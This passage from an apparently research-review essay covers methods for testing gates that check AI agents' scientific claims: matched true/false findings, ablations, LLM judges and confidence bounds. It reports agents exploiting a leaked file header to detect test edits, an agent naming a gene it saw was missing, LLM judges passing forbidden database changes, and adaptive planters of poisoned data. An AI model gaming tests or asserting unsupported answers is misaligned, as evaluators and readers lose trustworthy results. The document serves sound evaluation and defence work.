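A system can also avoid false conclusions by reaching none. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested pipelines in which several agents check scientific claims, using five language models and three kinds of task. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, the pipelines often answered "uncertain" and missed many true claims. In many conditions, the pipelines accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate (FDR), which divides by the number of accepted claims, was undefined. Recording it as zero in a results table would make the defence look perfect.

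GPT-5.4 made the opposite error by labelling nearly every claim valid, and its FDR was 75%. A judge that accepts everything has an FDR equal to the share of false claims it receives, so this figure may reflect the mix of claims more than the model. The same pipeline made some models too cautious and another too permissive, so a result from one model is a poor guide to how another will behave.

A gate is sometimes right to abstain. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, argue that in science an unsupported conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion. A test can separate justified caution from evasion if it includes some claims that the available evidence cannot settle. "Uncertain" is the correct answer to those claims, but it counts as a missed finding when the evidence is sufficient. The test should report how many true claims the gate accepted, rejected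 and left undecided, and the same for false claims.

### Planting true and false findings alike

None of the experiments described so far is a full test, though most of the parts of one already exist. A full test starts with matched pairs of claims, one true and one false, that share a topic, format and apparent source. If only the false claims appeared in blog posts, a gate could score well just by rejecting blog posts.

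Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, show how to build such pairs from data. For each of 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, they made versions of the data files that left the evidence intact, removed it, or reversed it so that a different answer became correct. They recalculated a fixed statistic on every version to confirm that the edit had worked. This check also revealed mistakes in the original benchmark, where the data did not support the official answers to four of the 22 questions it could settle, so Zhang and Li dropped those four.

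Incidental differences between the original and edited versions of a file can spoil a test by revealing the edit. During development, one agent discovered an edit from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. Zhang and Li then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program so that the versions would differ only in their evidence.

A single correct answer is weak evidence of good judgement. On one benchmark, Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any data. In only 41% of cases did they both give the right answer and respond properly when the evidence was removed or changed. One agent had to name the gene that identifies a type of blood-vessel cell, but the researchers had deleted that gene from the dataset. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and named it anyway, and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

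Zhang and Li's measure is not enough to test defences against planted findings, because it counts following reversed data as correct, and an attacker also reverses data. An agent that accepted every file would do well on their measure but badly against the poisoned hiring dataset. A test of these defences should therefore supply sound independent evidence with some of the false files, so that a good system could reject them, and omit it with others, where the right response is to withhold judgement.

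The falsehoods should also vary in how obvious they are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The errors were subtle (such as a number changed in the second decimal place), clear, or blatant (such as percentages that add up to more than 100). The AI reviewers generally caught more of the blatant errors, so an average detection rate would depend on how many of each kind the experimenters inserted. They also had every reviewer read a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms, which were below 10% for most systems.

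### Four conditions and two models

The same claims should then go through four versions of the system:

1. The model decides alone.
2. The model has the rules in its prompt but still decides.
3. The model has the same prompt, and code enforces the rules.
4. The model decides alone, and a program then rejects its accepted claims at random until it accepts as few as the coded version does.

Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the instructions. Comparing the second and third shows the effect of enforcement, provided everything else is equal. So if the coded gate triggers new measurements, the model in the second condition must receive them too. This comparison was missing for the retesting gate. The fourth condition shows how much of the improvement comes from simply accepting fewer findings.

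The average result of random rejection can be calculated without a separate experiment, unless a rejection sends the agent back to try again. A second attempt may be better whatever the reason for the rejection, so the experiment must include a random version that sends agents back as often as the gate does.

A weaker and a stronger model should each go through all four conditions. The following counts are invented, for 100 true and 100 false claims:

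| Claims accepted, true / false | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 / 60 | 84 / 16 |
| Model told the rules | 75 / 45 | 82 / 8 |
| Rules in code | 60 / 10 | 64 / 6 |
| Random rejection | 40 / 30 | 59 / 11 |

With the weaker model, enforcement prevents 35 more false acceptances than the instructions alone, but it also blocks 15 true claims. With the stronger model, it prevents two more and blocks 18 true claims, and about 9% of accepted claims are false with or without enforcement. The coded rules beat random rejection with both models, so a designer who made only that comparison would not see that the rules add little with the stronger model.

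The peer-review experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues shows a real pattern of this kind. They gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the share of errors found was:

| | Short request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% |

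The instructions helped the weakest reviewer most and barely helped the strongest. The choice of model mattered more, since even with the instructions Gemini found far fewer errors than GPT-5.5 did without them.

Zubeldia and colleagues also compared instructions with enforcement. Their reviewer, Skepthical, follows the same instructions as one version of Claude Code, but Skepthical always fetches the cited papers, whereas Claude Code may skip that step. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors and Claude Code found 27%. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53%, and Claude Code and two of the single models did slightly better. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned the machine-learning literature, so fetching the papers added little. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference in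 astrophysics.

### Removing gates and planting unfamiliar flaws

If the coded version does better, the next step is to find out which gates are responsible. Zheng removed the criterion that requires enough data for the size of the gain, and no results changed. The criterion requires *n* ≥ (2σ/μ)², where *n* is the number of observations, μ the average gain and σ its standard deviation. Removing it made no difference because it is equivalent to requiring a t-statistic of at least 2, and any strategy that passes the correction for 40 tries already has a higher one.

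Gates can overlap, as CONFIRM's did, so it helps to run each gate alone as well and record its verdict on every true and false claim. The rejection counts that Li and colleagues published for OmniScientist show where agents go wrong, but they can't show how many of the rejected results were sound, because the correct answers weren't known.

The set of falsehoods must also include flaws that no gate was written for. A coded gate will pass such a flaw every time. *VReAct* (2026), which describes an agent with a check at each stage of its work, points out that consistent verdicts are therefore no evidence that the verdicts are correct. People who have not seen the gates should choose some of the flaws, much as one member of Gyevnár's team altered the datasets while another wrote the prompts. Results for flaws that the gates were written to catch should be reported separately from results for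 other flaws, since an average would again depend on the mix.

Finally, the planter should be able to adapt. In the first round, the planter knows nothing about the gate, but in the second it can read the gate's code, see why each attempt was rejected and try again. Taloni and colleagues' invented medical data improved greatly after one such round of feedback. The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If a gate passes 1% of false claims and each attempt is independent, a planter who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

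### Scoring the conclusion

The final score should depend on what the agent's report concludes, not only on the gate's verdicts. An agent might repeat a rejected claim in its report, and a single accepted copy of a false claim can mislead later readers, as it did in the shared-memory benchmark.

Another language model usually then scores the conclusions. Im compared such a judge with a benchmark's own check of the final database. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of episodes. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden database changes in the episodes they labelled, and the judge passed at least 10 of them, even when given the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the document. When given it, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted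 correctly.

A trivial program caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred. It needed the answer key, so it could not replace a judge in a live service. But an experiment with planted claims has an answer key, which a scorer can use.

An answer key can also be out of date, so it has to change along with the data. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence for an answer, the benchmark's official scoring still gave agents 77% of the credit for repeating that answer. When they reversed the evidence, an agent that followed the new data got no credit.

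Another useful check is whether the experiment finds differences where none exist. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compares pairs of runs of the same undefended agent, so any significant difference is a false alarm. There were three in 52 pairs, about what a 5% test should produce. The researchers also added improvements of known size to the results to see whether their statistical tests would detect them. One cautious test always detected a 10-point improvement in some settings and never did in others. If an experiment could not have detected a 10-point difference, finding no difference is little evidence that the gate had no effect.

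### What zero failures can show

Several of the defences described earlier had no failures at all in some test. How much that proves depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is *u*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. An exact two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper bound is the value of *u* that makes this chance 2.5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

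A gate that fails 37% of the time would still show no failures in about one of every 40 sets of eight trials.

| Result | Failures | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| EviBound, false claims | 0 of 8 | 37% |
| CONFIRM-Full, all flawed controls | 0 of 150 | 2.4% |
| CONFIRM-Full, site-confounded controls | 0 of 42 | 8.4% |
| CONFIRM-Full, underpowered controls | 0 of 21 | 16% |
| CONFIRM-Full, nonreplicating controls | 0 of 3 | 71% |
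| Provenance audit, false results without a caveat | 0 of 150 | 2.4% |
| Retesting gate, corrupted feedback | 0 of 96 | 3.8% |
| Zheng's gate, false adoptions at a t of 1.00 | 0 of 5 | 52% |

Chen argues that intervals add nothing when an effect is all-or-nothing, and compares this to asking whether parachutes reduce deaths. But only EviBound's record lookup is all-or-nothing, not the behaviour of the whole system. For a single trial, the formula gives an upper bound of 97.5%.

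A large total can include very few tests of a particular flaw, as the rows for *CONFIRM* show. Its 150 controls support a fairly low failure rate for that mix of flaws. But only three of them tested a finding that failed to appear in a second dataset, which is too few to rule out a gate that fails on that flaw more than half the time.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Gyevnár and colleagues ran the provenance audit 150 times, but on only 10 poisoned datasets, with three agents each examining every dataset five times. If an audit that works on a dataset once nearly always works on it again, the relevant count is closer to 0 misses in 10, with an upper bound of 31%. The correct upper bound for new datasets is between 2.4% and 31%, depending on how similar the results of repeated runs are. The 10,716 failed attempts to get CONFIRM's controls past its gates aren't independent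 either, because they were all revisions of the same 150 claims.

Showing that a gate rarely fails takes many trials: with no failures, 72 independent trials are needed to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%. Even when that bound is low, many of the accepted claims could be false if most incoming claims are false. Suppose again that one claim in ten is true and that CONFIRM-Full accepts 41% of the true ones. Its perfect score on the controls is compatible with accepting up to 2.4% of the false ones. At that rate, about 35% of the claims it accepted would be false.
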